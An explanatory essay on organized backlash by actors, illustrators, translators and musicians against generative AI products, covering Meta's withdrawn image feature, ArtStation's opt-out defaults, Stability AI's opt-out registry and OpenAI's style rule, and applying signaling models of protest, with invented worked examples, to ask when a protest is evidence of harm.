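# Organized professional backlash and AI deployment decisions

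## The professions, the companies and the decisions in dispute

On 7 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched a feature that let people make AI images of any adult with a public Instagram account, unless the account holder opted out. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a talent agency and privacy advocates objected, and Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. In an update to its announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta wrote that the feature had "missed the mark".

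The withdrawal is one episode in a dispute that has run since 2022 between people who make pictures, texts, performances and music for a living and companies that build or use generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces such things on request after training on large collections of human work. Organized professional backlash is collective action by members of an occupation against an AI product or practice, through protest, strike, boycott, open letter or withdrawal of work. A concession is a change to a product, policy or contract that gives the objectors some of what they asked for. Meta's withdrawal counts as a concession, though an unusual one, because SAG-AFTRA had demanded that Meta ask people before using their pictures, and Meta instead removed the feature altogether while keeping the rest of its image generator in service.

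### What a company decides

A deployment decision is a company's choice about whether, when and how to release an AI product, including its defaults, its blocked outputs, its training data and its withdrawal. The disputes have touched seven kinds:

- Release: Meta opened its image generator, Muse Image, to users of its Meta AI chatbot in July 2026.
- Delay: Meta held the same generator back from Facebook, Messenger and advertisers until later. This is a mild case, a launch in stages; a company can also sit on a finished product for months.
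- Default setting, meaning what happens to people who do nothing: in September 2026 the art portfolio site ArtStation made protection against AI training the default for its artists, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation will block AI crawlers from scraping artists' work*.
- Blocked output: Meta told Axios, for *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, that its tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.
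- Training data: Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, confirmed that the company trains its image generator on Instagram pictures, as Creative Bloq reported in *Artists threaten to leave Instagram in droves over AI art training*.
- Licence: CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, announced in *Can my models still be licensed for AI training?* that from 15 May 2026 buyers could get training rights only through agreements that CGTrader itself negotiates.
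- Withdrawal: Meta's three-day feature.

Much of the dispute is over whether a company must get a person's agreement before using their work or likeness (opt-in) or may use it unless they refuse (opt-out). The default matters because many people never hear that there is a setting to change, and Meta did not notify people when a stranger made an image of them.

ArtStation first made its "NoAI" tag optional and later applied it to all uploads. It introduced the tag in December 2022, which artists could use to ask AI developers to leave a picture alone. *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explains that ArtStation did not tag everything because it did not want to become "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research". ArtStation considered untagged pictures neither allowed nor disallowed for training, and left the matter to copyright law. A month earlier, its rival DeviantArt had introduced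 a similar flag that was already selected for every artist, as described in *All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* (2022). ArtStation turned its tag on for all uploads almost four years later, after Epic Games had sold the site to a company called KitBash. The tag protects artists only as far as AI developers respect it, and Creative Bloq's *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art* reports that KitBash was still working on ways to make it harder for bots to scrape the site.

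### Labs, deployers and the reach of a strike

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, build AI models. Deployers, such as film studios, streaming services and publishers, use AI in their own business. One company can be both. ArtStation, CGTrader and the record companies fit neither description well. They build no models, but they hold the work that labs want, so their choices affect what a lab can license or easily collect.

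The distinction matters most for strikes. Strikers withhold their labour from an employer, who loses money while production is stopped. An actors' strike affects an AI lab that has never hired actors only later and indirectly, if the studios sign a contract that limits their use of AI and therefore what they will buy from the lab. Companies that did not sign can carry on as before. SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a four-year contract of this kind in June 2026, with more than 90% of votes in favour on a turnout of about 19%. The other parties are studios and streaming services, and the union's leaders say the terms protect members against synthetic actors (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

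American musicians are using the same indirect route. In October 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, which has more than 80,000 members, launched a campaign aimed at Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records, because these companies own the recordings and sign the licences with AI firms. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), the union wants its members to be able to approve or refuse the use of their recordings in AI training, and to receive credit and a share of the money. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), on a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, says it is legally unclear whether the owner of a recording can bargain away interests that belong to the person playing on it.

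Many illustrators and translators lack even this route because they have no employer to strike against. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists*, self-employed people held 58% of the 53,400 jobs in that category in 2025. The category also includes potters and sculptors, so the share for illustrators alone may differ. The same agency's *Interpreters and Translators* puts the self-employed share at only 28% of 73,900 jobs, but that count includes interpreters on staff at hospitals and schools.

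Freelancing is more clearly the norm in Europe, at least in subtitling and dubbing. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, 2026) analysed answers collected in summer 2022 from 1,841 translators in 23 countries. It found that they mostly work freelance and often in isolation. Earlier interview research from the Nordic countries, which the paper reviews, placed translators at the weakest end of long chains of contractors. British translation agencies also rely on networks of self-employed people, according to the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026). A translator who objects to machine translation may therefore be two or three contracts away from the company that chose it, and further still from the AI lab.

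Freelancers who want to bargain together can also run into competition law. When it consulted on a remedy, the European Commission (2021) explained that EU law in principle treats a self-employed person as an "undertaking", or business, and that businesses that agree on prices with one another risk breaking Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Two illustrators who agree on a minimum fee could therefore be breaking the law. The Commission eased this restriction in its *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022), which concern people who work alone and negotiate their working conditions with one or more client companies. However, the guidelines only clarify when "certain" self-employed people may negotiate collectively, as Voice of the Workers Weekly explained in *EU opens way to collective bargaining for the solo self-employed*,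 and they give freelancers no means of making a client negotiate.

### Who organizes

Four kinds of organizer appear in these disputes, and they differ in what they can threaten. Unions such as SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America and Britain's Equity can call strikes and sign contracts. Against Meta, SAG-AFTRA instead published instructions for opting out and recommended them to all Instagram users, including non-members.

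Professional associations usually cannot call strikes, so they lobby, publish and demonstrate. On 29 September 2026, the Dutch journalists' and authors' associations protested at Meta's Amsterdam office with Lira, a foundation that collects royalties for writers. Van der Ceelen (2026) reports in *Opstand.ai* that they spoke for translators, among others.

Talent agencies negotiate for individual clients and take a share of their earnings. CAA, one of Hollywood's largest agencies, called on Meta to require "clear, documented consent". Agencies have a commercial reason to want this, since agents can sell the use of a client's likeness if companies must ask permission for it. That motive is relevant context for the demand, but not an argument against it.

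Informal online campaigns have no members or officers. When ArtStation published its explanation in December 2022, a reply meant only to get more likes than the announcement drew 14,600, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. A company cannot tell how many of those people draw for a living, and it has nobody to settle with. The line between such campaigns and organized backlash is blurred, because artists who take their pictures off a platform together are truly withdrawing work, while liking a post takes almost no effort.

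The disputes at the portfolio sites came first, in the last two months of 2022. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023 over pay and AI, and Europe's federation of audiovisual translators declared its support. In 2024 artists angry about training on Instagram pictures moved in large numbers to Cara, a new rival app. The busiest year so far has been 2026. The writers' and actors' unions ratified new contracts in April and June without a strike, Meta withdrew its image feature in July, and the Amsterdam protest and ArtStation's change of default both came in September. The musicians' campaign followed in October. In November Equity secured what it called the first collective AI protections for performers in British film and television, as C21Media reported in *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). By early December more than 400 people in Australian cartooning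 and comics had signed an open letter against weaker copyright protection, all within four days, according to The Point's *Disbelief and anger* (2026). They addressed it to their government, another indirect way of reaching the labs.

### The complaints

Most of these groups' objections fall into four categories. One is the use of a person's voice or likeness without consent, usually in a digital replica, an AI-made copy of a particular performer's voice or likeness. Actors feel this keenly because they make their living with their faces, but the complaint does not depend on lost income and is not limited to actors. In July 2026, anyone with a public Instagram account had the same grievance. SAG-AFTRA demanded "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" for Instagram users generally, in a statement quoted in The Straits Times article *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

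Another complaint is that a lab has trained a model on people's books, pictures or recordings. People can object to this even if the model's output doesn't resemble anyone's work. They may demand payment, the right to refuse, or both. The Dutch authors' spokeswoman, Noor van der Heijden, told van der Ceelen that writers should have been paid for the use of their texts. The American musicians want both, so a lab that paid everyone without asking permission would meet only part of their demand.

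Another concern is replacement, the loss of paid work because clients use AI output instead of a professional's. Requiring consent to copy a person's likeness does not prevent this. A studio can cast a synthetic performer, an AI-generated performer that is not a copy of any particular person, and an actor may lose a part without having been copied. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects competition from AI to reduce the number of illustrators in the United States over the decade to 2035, and projects a modest fall for the wider group of fine artists, from 28,900 jobs to 28,000. It projects slight growth for interpreters and translators because it expects a diverse population, globalization and military and security work to create demand. It also says AI cannot fully take over many of these jobs because computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, a judgement about quality that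 could soon be out of date.

Falling pay for the work that remains is a separate harm from losing work, though people often mention the two together. *Love's labour's found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) analysed an October 2023 survey of 216 freelance translators in Britain and found strong dissatisfaction with earnings and prospects, which respondents saw as eroded by technology, market concentration and pressure on prices. These findings reflect respondents' perceptions rather than their financial records, and a majority still called the work fulfilling.

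A fourth complaint, that the output is poor or unsafe, concerns the public more than the profession, since viewers are the ones who have to put up with bad subtitles. Nikolić and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which nineteen freelance subtitlers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland worried about quality and named machine translation, unskilled newcomers and bad source material among the causes. Subtitlers are well placed to notice such faults, but they also gain if clients believe them, so the claim needs checking against the subtitles themselves.

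A single case can involve several of these complaints. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, told CNN in *Artists quitting Instagram, Facebook over AI fears* (2026) that someone had made AI versions of his paintings and listed them on fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. The culprit had used his work without permission and competed with him for buyers, who took the profiles for real artists. An opt-out from training would do little for those buyers, while a label on AI pictures might help them but would not compensate Burnham. It therefore helps to ask which complaint a concession addresses.

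### The questions and the evidence

These disputes raise three questions: what companies changed after the protests, whether the protests caused the changes, and how often this kind of pressure changes a company's decisions. Company announcements and union contracts give the terms and dates of the changes, but the order of events doesn't establish their cause. Meta credited "feedback" without naming its source, and in the same week it had heard from a union, a talent agency, the consumer group Public Citizen, a well-known actor and many ordinary users. Studies of boycotts in other industries help answer the third question.

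Organized resistance may be a signal of harm, meaning an observable event that should change a decision-maker's estimate of how likely the harm is, or it may show only that the protesters are well organized. Researchers can use theory to specify what would distinguish the two cases, and surveys and labour-market studies to test whether the losses that people protest about have happened.

A lab that uses a profession's objections could end up serving that profession's interests at everyone else's expense, or simply paying its critics to go quiet. The closest evidence on how to avoid this comes from trials in which AI companies and professions met before a product was finished, and from contracts that require an employer to consult.

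## Theory: what a protest can tell a decision-maker

A company that releases an image generator can see how many people use it and what they ask for, but not that a publisher has stopped commissioning covers or that a buyer has paid a fake profile for what she thinks is a Matty Burnham watercolour. The people harmed by such events notice them early, but each sees very little, perhaps one cancelled job that could have a dozen causes. If thousands of them protest about what they have seen, the company may learn something from the protest as a whole that no single person knew.

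Protest also requires some sacrifice. Signing a letter takes a minute, a demonstration takes a day, and a strike can cost months of wages, which people seldom give up for a belief they barely hold. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) used this point to criticize a survey that asked people in Leipzig, a year after the mass demonstrations of 1989, whether they had thought their own participation would make a difference. Respondents had no incentive to answer accurately, and by then everyone knew that the demonstrations had succeeded. She argued that what people do when it requires sacrifice is better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell a pollster.

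People who expect to lose income have a reason to protest whether or not anyone else is harmed. A company that hears from them needs to know how much more likely they would be to protest if others were being harmed than if they weren't.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal: how many times more probable the event is if the harm is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is short if one writes chances as odds, so that a 20% chance becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25:

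odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Suppose a lab puts the chance that its new dubbing tool will seriously harm people outside the acting profession at 20%. Voice actors dislike the tool and will probably protest either way, with probability 0.8 if the harm is real and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. Out of 100 such tools, 20 would be harmful and 16 of those would draw a protest, but so would 48 of the 80 harmless ones. Since only 16 of the 64 protested tools would be harmful, a protest raises the chance of harm only to 25%.

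A different complaint might change the lab's estimate a lot. Suppose a group of actors turns down paid work to document that the tool imitates named people who never agreed to it. If the probability of this is 0.5 given harm and 0.05 without it, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the estimated chance of harm rises to 71%.

Some people have no organization, such as viewers scattered over many countries who depend on dubbing. If they protest with probability 0.1 when the tool harms them and 0.05 when it does not, their silence lowers the chance of harm only to 19%. The voice actors' silence would be much stronger evidence against harm, because they rarely keep quiet.

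| Event (all figures invented) | Probability if the harm is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized profession protests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Organized profession stays silent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Specific, costly complaint | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| Unorganized group protests | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 33% |
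| Unorganized group stays silent | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19% |

Adding up protests is risky because they may share a source. Three unions that had each looked into the tool separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would together raise the chance to 37%. If all three were repeating one federation's circular, the lab's estimate should stay at 25%.

### Lohmann's model: who turns out

A lab has no table of such probabilities, so it has to reason about why people turn out. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) models this problem for a political leader who can keep a policy or change it. Each member of the public privately knows something about which choice is better, and may join a protest at some personal sacrifice. The leader sees only the size of the turnout.

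Some extremists protest regardless of what they privately know, to push the leader their way. Others stay at home because they hope to gain if the leader decides in ignorance. Moderates who hardly care which policy wins do not think protesting is worth the effort. Activist moderates care enough to protest, but do so only if their own information favours a change. The leader therefore estimates how many of the protesters are extremists, subtracts them, and changes the policy if the remainder exceeds a threshold.

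Among illustrators, the extremists would be those who sign every letter against every image generator. An activist moderate might be an illustrator who uses AI for rough sketches and objects to it only once imitations of her own pictures go on sale. Suppose a lab estimates that 900 people would sign any such letter and that 200 more signatures would change its mind. A letter with 1,000 names would then change nothing, because it has only 100 more than the lab expected. If only 50 people in the trade habitually signed, 300 names would be enough.

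The inference fails if the lab guesses wrongly about the 900, and it also misses whatever the people at home know. More protest does not always lead to better decisions. In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann, 1994), a vote already gathers some of what people know, and protest beforehand can add noise and make a mistaken result more likely.

One more protester rarely matters, so it is unclear why a self-interested person would take part. Lohmann's essay on East Germany offers an explanation using a small game. Ten people can overturn a regime if at least three of them act. Success is worth 1 to each, and each would privately lose some amount between 0 and 1 by acting. In one equilibrium nobody acts, but in another everyone who would lose less than about 0.28 does, and 0.28 is also the chance that one person's action is decisive. So some turnout can be explained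 without altruism or delusion. Lohmann conceded that crowds of thousands or millions are much harder to explain this way, and Leipzig's largest demonstration drew more than 300,000.

### Battaglini's model: when numbers stop helping

In Lohmann's model, the leader learns from activist moderates because they stay at home when they have nothing to report. In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) proved that if each person's information is too imprecise, nobody has reason to do this, and the policymaker can learn nothing from a protest, however many informed people there are. In *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) built a simpler version of the model to test in experiments, and they intended it to apply to boards and chief executives as well as governments.

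Their reasoning also applies to a lab facing a petition by illustrators, again with invented numbers. The tool initially has a 50% chance of being harmful, and each illustrator's own experience correctly indicates whether it is 70% of the time. The lab will withdraw the tool only if it is 75% sure of harm (odds of 3 to 1). The illustrators lose less from a needless withdrawal, so they want the tool withdrawn once the chance of harm exceeds one in three (odds of 1 to 2). Signing itself takes no effort and carries no risk.

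Consider an illustrator whose commissions have held steady. Her experience suggests that the tool is harmless, so an honest petitioner would not sign. But her signature matters only if it is the one that tips the lab, and she reasons about that case:

1. With her signature, the lab has just reached odds of 3 to 1.
2. If everyone else signs honestly, one signature multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. Without hers, the odds are therefore 3 ÷ 2.33, or 1.29.
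3. Her own reassuring experience lowers them by the same factor, to 0.55.
4. She wants the tool withdrawn at any odds above 0.5, so she signs.

Every illustrator with steady commissions can reason the same way, so they all sign whether or not the tool is harmful. The lab knows this and ignores the petition, and would ignore it even with ten thousand more names.

An informative protest is impossible if the lab's bar divided by the protesters' bar exceeds the square of the factor by which one honest signature moves the odds. Here the ratio is 6 (3 ÷ 0.5) and the square is about 5.4 (2.33²), so the protest cannot be informative. If the illustrators' experience were right 80% of the time, the square would be 16 and this condition would no longer rule out an informative protest. Once protesters are well enough informed and their conflict of interest with the lab is small enough, the number of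 protesters begins to matter. Battaglini showed that as the crowd grows without limit, the policymaker can learn everything its members collectively know.

The petition fails because the lab cannot commit in advance to how it will respond. Battaglini and colleagues point out that if the lab had promised to withdraw the tool at a stated number of signatures, the petition would work like an election, and elections generally pool what voters know. A company may have good reasons not to make that promise.

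Protests can also be more informative if the protesters share their experiences first. An illustrator who hears from fifty colleagues has much better information than her own orders give her, and a group whose pooled experience is reassuring has reason to hold back. But the group then acts as a block, so the lab should count groups rather than individual protesters. Even if a union surveys 20,000 members before it objects, its objection is one signal, though it may be a well-informed one.

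Experiments partly support the idea that few people reason about petitions the way the illustrator with steady commissions does. Participants played citizens and policymakers, some in a laboratory and some on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They acted on their own information more often than the theory predicts. But when the conflict of interest was large, protests were less informative and policymakers paid less attention to them. Letting groups share what they knew made protests more informative in both samples. Overconfidence may also make protests more informative, since people who are too sure of their own experience will act on it.

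*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) adds two features of real protests, a cost of taking part and activists who come regardless. Some people enjoy protesting and always go, others find it too costly and never go, and only those in between decide based on their information. The policymaker can learn more when the difference in turnout between the harmful and harmless cases is larger relative to the random variation in the number of activists who always go.

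As an invented example, suppose a lab expects 1,200 protesters if a tool is harmful and 1,000 if it is not, and 1,200 come. If the number of regulars typically varies by 400, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the lab has learned almost nothing. If it varies by 50, the ratio is about 3,000.

With these additions, the puzzle about the tipping signature no longer matters, and making it harder to protest can make a protest more credible, because people with little to report stay away. But when people care too much about winning, those with reassuring information turn out too, and if the policymaker is also hard to persuade, the protest loses its credibility. This is a problem for the professions in the AI disputes, since the people with the most to lose may be the hardest to believe about anything beyond their own losses.

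### Who organizes, who leaves and who strikes

All these models take a public as given and describe which of its members turn out. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some publics can hardly turn out at all. Everyone in a group gets a shared benefit, such as a tax rebate for property owners, whether or not they helped win it, so each would rather the others paid for it. The group is still likely to get the benefit if one member would gain more from it than its whole cost.

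Suppose a campaign for consent rules costs £50,000 and would bring in £1 million. If ten talent agencies share the gain equally, each would receive £100,000 and would pay for the whole campaign alone. If 20,000 freelance illustrators share it, each would receive £50, and none would pay for the campaign alone. The harm is the same size in both cases, but a company that judges harm by the volume of protest will hear from the agencies and miss the illustrators. It will miss the viewers of bad subtitles even more completely. Lindqvist, Oser and colleagues report in *Politically active people are better represented than inactive ones* that the bias extends to results, and they count protesters among the active.

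A decision-maker who knows this can correct for it. In Lohmann (1995), *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, people can act for the status quo, act against it or abstain, and the policymaker also learns from the abstentions. The meaning of an abstention depends on how easily that person could have acted. In the worked example, silence from scattered viewers moved the estimate by one point, while silence from the voice actors moved it by nine.

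In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished customers or members who leave a failing organization (exit) from those who stay and complain (voice). A company loses money through exit but learns what went wrong through voice, and it listens harder if it believes the speaker could leave. Exit can also weaken voice, because when the people who care most leave, fewer remain to complain. When artists moved from Instagram to Cara in 2024, Meta lost some of the users best placed to warn it about the next feature, so fewer complaints on Instagram would not have proved that users were content.

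Complaints can reflect real changes in quality. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) found that tweets to large American airlines increased as service got worse. Their theory is that customers are more likely to complain where few firms compete. But passengers want planes to run on time, and the airline doesn't threaten their livelihoods, so the finding applies more to complaints from ordinary users than to those from a profession.

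John Hicks raised a puzzle about strikes in 1932. A strike costs both sides money, so if both could foresee the settlement, they would do better to sign it on the first day. One explanation in economics for why strikes still happen is that the company knows something the union does not, usually how much it can afford.

Here is an example with invented figures. Over a one-year contract a studio will earn either £10 million or £4 million before it pays the disputed sum, and the union thinks the higher figure has an 80% chance. The union asks for £6 million a year now, or £3 million a year after a six-month strike. A rich studio signs at once because it keeps £4 million that way and only £3.5 million by holding out. A poor studio would lose £2 million by signing, so it accepts the strike and makes £0.5 million. The union receives £5.1 million on average, compared with the £4 million that either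 studio would accept on the first day. The plan works only if the union can keep to its timetable, because both sides would gain by settling early once the studio has refused.

In this model, a strike shows the union that the studio is short of money, but not whether synthetic performers harm anyone. The model can also be reversed, so that the studio learns from the union. If the studio does not know how much actors care about control over their digital replicas compared with pay, it learns this when they refuse an offer of higher pay during a strike. This helps the studio write a contract, but it is only indirect evidence about the public.

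### Whether lost income counts

A sceptic could explain nearly everything in these disputes as professions protecting their income. Professions ask for royalties and for limits on synthetic performers, and would ask for them even if the output were flawless. They organize because their stakes are large and concentrated, as Olson predicted. They need not be lying: a subtitler who stands to lose her work can sincerely come to believe that machine subtitles are worse than they are. The small publisher who could afford a translation for the first time has no association to organize a protest. Suppose, to invent figures again, that 1,000 translators lose £5,000 a year each while a million readers save £8 each. The readers gain £8 million and the translators lose £5 million, but only the translators will demonstrate, and a lab that gives way to them takes more from the readers than it saves the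 translators.

The best reply accepts most of the sceptic's argument but holds that it defines harm too narrowly. Protest was a weak signal in the worked example because the example counted only harm to people outside the profession. If lost income also counts, people who protest because they expect to lose their work are telling the lab about a harm it wants to know about. If the probability of protest were, say, 0.8 with harm and 0.2 without it, the ratio would be 4, and the same protest would raise the chance of harm from 20% to 50%.

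There are reasons to count the translators' loss. Losing £5,000 out of £25,000 changes a person's life in a way that saving £8 does not, so adding up the pounds understates the harm to translators. Some of them can also say that their texts were used without payment to help train the system that undercuts them, which makes this unlike ordinary competition from a rival translator.

Deciding that a loss counts does not settle what to do about it. Almost every successful product takes business from somebody, so a rule against all such losses would stop most products. The loss has to be weighed against readers' savings, and it may call for payment or notice, whereas a forged likeness calls for the company to stop. Protesters are also reporting what they expect, so labour-market studies have to measure how much work has gone. The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who would ignore the protests,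 but the sceptic is still right that income-driven protest is fair evidence that a profession expects to lose and poor evidence that anybody else will.

### What should mark an informative protest

To test the theory, a researcher could collect past complaints about technology, record their features before looking up what happened, and count how often the alleged harm appeared. Four features should be associated with more frequent harm.

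Complaints should prove right more often when their backers give something up to make them. By this measure, a reply that 14,600 people liked is nearly worthless as evidence. But the sacrifice has to be large compared with what the protesters stand to win, because someone defending a career will give up a great deal whether or not their claims about other people are true. Sacrifice should also matter more for some groups than for others. *Information, Access and Contributions* (Lohmann 1993) presents a model of lobbying in which groups whose interests match the public's get a hearing without paying and report truthfully, while groups whose interests conflict with the public's must pay to be credible. This part of the theory fails if strikers' warnings about the public turn out no more accurate than those of people who only signed a petition.

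Specific complaints should work better than general ones, because a false specific complaint is easy to expose. When SAG-AFTRA objected in July 2026 that Meta's feature used people's pictures without asking them, anyone with an Instagram account could check the claim within minutes, but nobody can check a warning that AI will ruin culture. Clear demands do seem to work better on politicians. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the attention of the US Congress, argues that focused messages are more likely to affect policy. Whether focused complaints are also more accurate, and not just more influential, remains to be tested.

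Broad support should count when it includes people who rarely protest or trades whose interests differ, but a thousand more signatures from the usual signatories should add little. Timing also matters. In *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age*, Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) studied France's Yellow Vests, a movement that grew quickly online in 2018, and concluded that moderates leave when radicals turn violent. A lab that looks at a campaign only after its moderates have left may wrongly decide that they never had a complaint.

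Agreement from people with no stake should be strong evidence for a protest's claim, and agreement from people who stand to gain from the product should be stronger still. When privacy advocates backed the actors against Meta, their support was better evidence than that of CAA, which can sell what a consent rule protects. If translators warn that machine subtitles are unsafe, agreement from a second translators' association adds little. Objections from deaf viewers who would welcome more and cheaper subtitles should carry much more weight with a lab. Such viewers seldom organize, so a lab that wants their evidence will usually have to ask them.

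## Image generators and the illustrators' protests

Illustrators joined their first large protest by posting a picture, which took each of them a few minutes. Film and game studios look for artists on ArtStation, and in early December 2022 AI-generated images began to appear on its home page, where artists hoped employers would notice their own work. Many artists were also angry that AI companies had trained image generators on their portfolios without asking. The complaints about the home page and about training need different remedies, and ArtStation has dealt with them at different speeds.

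The protest picture was a red prohibition sign over the letters "AI". Futurism traced it to a post by the artist Alexander Nanitchkov on 5 December. On 13 December members began uploading it to their own portfolios, and a day later thousands of copies had filled the site's trending page, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators*. Futurism pointed out that the uploads could not spoil the generators' output, despite some people's belief that they would, because companies had already trained the existing models on older collections of pictures.

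ArtStation replied on 14 December. According to the text Kotaku Australia printed, it planned tags that would let artists allow or forbid training, separately for commercial and non-commercial AI, and the tags would be off by default. Moderators also took down protest pictures, as Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported, and artists reposted them with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening". Other artists deleted their accounts.

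The "NoAI" tag followed on 16 December. It added an instruction to AI systems to the code of a tagged page, and new terms of service barred companies from training on tagged work. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*, Nanitchkov told followers he wanted the tag on by default. In *Off By Default*, an artist posting as art_of_pilgrim accused ArtStation of protecting "only your relationship with these AI companies". ArtStation denied having any business deals with AI art generators. Artnet News reported that artists had to tag their pictures one at a time, but ArtStation described an account setting that covered all of a person's current and future projects, so the report was either out of date or mistaken.

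The crowding complaint got a filter in February 2023, which let users hide AI images from the home page galleries, search and marketplace.

Both complaints came up again in September 2026. KitBash, which makes tools for 3D artists, had announced its purchase of ArtStation on 10 August, and within a month the site opted both existing work and new uploads out of AI training by default. Artists who are happy to have AI companies train on their work can turn this setting off. ArtStation also began working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, while still admitting ordinary search engines so that recruiters can find artists. The new owners admitted that the existing filter and label had not stopped AI images from burying other work, but 80 Level noted that they had not explained what would replace these tools or when. They still allow AI-generated art on the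 site.

Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, summed up artists' reactions as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". The second group has a point, since anyone could have scraped an untagged portfolio in the years before the new default, and the change doesn't affect copies that AI companies already hold.

### Stability AI and "Have I Been Trained?"

On the day the protest pictures filled ArtStation's trending page, Stability AI offered to leave pictures out of Stable Diffusion 3 if their owners registered them on a website called "Have I Been Trained?" The company had trained its Stable Diffusion image generator on data from LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of links to billions of captioned pictures on the web. Spawning, an organization that the musician Holly Herndon and her husband Mat Dryhurst had founded that September, ran the website, where people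 could search those lists.

Artists searched the site for their work, selected the pictures they wanted excluded and submitted claims, which Spawning's staff checked by hand. Spawning then passed the list to Stability AI. Registration closed on 3 March 2023, and Spawning announced that it had collected opt-outs for 80 million works.

Only about 40,000 of the 80 million opt-outs came through the website itself, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as the picture agency Shutterstock. Some platforms had asked their artists, while others had excluded images by default, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. The total mostly reflects decisions by a few companies, so it can't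 be read as a count of objections or of artists who objected. The influence of these companies is also why the argument over ArtStation's default mattered so much.

The Decoder put the total at about 3% of the roughly two billion images that Stable Diffusion had been trained on. That total was under 2% of LAION's full collection of more than five billion images.

Artists objected to the registry for several reasons, and many wanted an opt-in system instead. They had to sign up with another website and provide more information to remove their work from a collection they had never agreed to join. Spawning had no tool ready for removing all of an artist's pictures at once. Because LAION's lists contain links, a painting that fans had reposted on five sites could appear five times, and the artist had to find every copy. The offer also covered only the next model, and nobody could untrain the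 copies of versions 1 and 2 already on thousands of people's computers.

In May 2023, in a statement for a hearing in the US House of Representatives, Stability AI repeated its promise to honour opt-outs in its coming releases (Stability AI, 2023). It released Stable Diffusion 3 for download in June 2024 without listing the pictures it had trained the model on, so artists who opted out cannot check whether the company kept its promise.

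Futurism credited the ArtStation protest with making Stability AI change course. The timing fits, but Dryhurst said in VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* that Spawning had been talking to Stability AI and LAION for months and that both had been "immediately responsive". The law may also have played a part. Open Future pointed out that EU rules already let rights holders opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections, except when it is done for academic research. Stability AI was therefore partly offering European artists a way to use a right they already had.

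### Stable Diffusion 2 lost artists' names by another route

Three weeks before the protest, Stable Diffusion users noticed that asking for a picture in the style of a named artist no longer worked well. The change was not a concession to illustrators.

In an image generator of this kind, a text encoder turns the user's words into numbers, and an image model uses those numbers to guide the picture. The first version of Stable Diffusion used an encoder that OpenAI had trained on its private collection of captioned pictures, and that encoder responded strongly to many artists' names. For version 2, Stability AI switched to an encoder developed by LAION. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, credited the new encoder with a real improvement in quality. It had learned from different captions, and the same names had much less effect.

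Stability AI had changed how well artists' names worked in prompts, but their pictures could still be in the training data. Opting out removes an artist's pictures from that data, but the name may still work if enough copies or imitations remain. Because users have their own copy of the model, they can also restore a lost style by training it further on the artist's pictures.

### OpenAI's rule on living artists

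OpenAI never released its image generators for download, so it could restrict how people used them. When it announced DALL-E 3 in September 2023, it said the model would decline requests for images in the style of a living artist. It also offered artists a form to exclude their images from the training of future models.

OpenAI's refusal depends on the system recognizing that a request is about a living artist, which is easier for a famous name than for a little-known illustrator who may be just as easy to imitate. A user who omits the name and describes the artist's heavy outlines and faded greens may still get a similar image. The rule also has no bearing on whether OpenAI trained on the artist's work.

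In May 2024 OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager that would let creators and rights holders tell the company what they owned and whether it could train on it. The tool would recognize their text, images, audio and video wherever they appeared. That would have addressed one of the main complaints about Spawning's registry, which was that artists had to find each copy of their work themselves. OpenAI hoped to have Media Manager ready by 2025, but still had not released it a year after the announcement.

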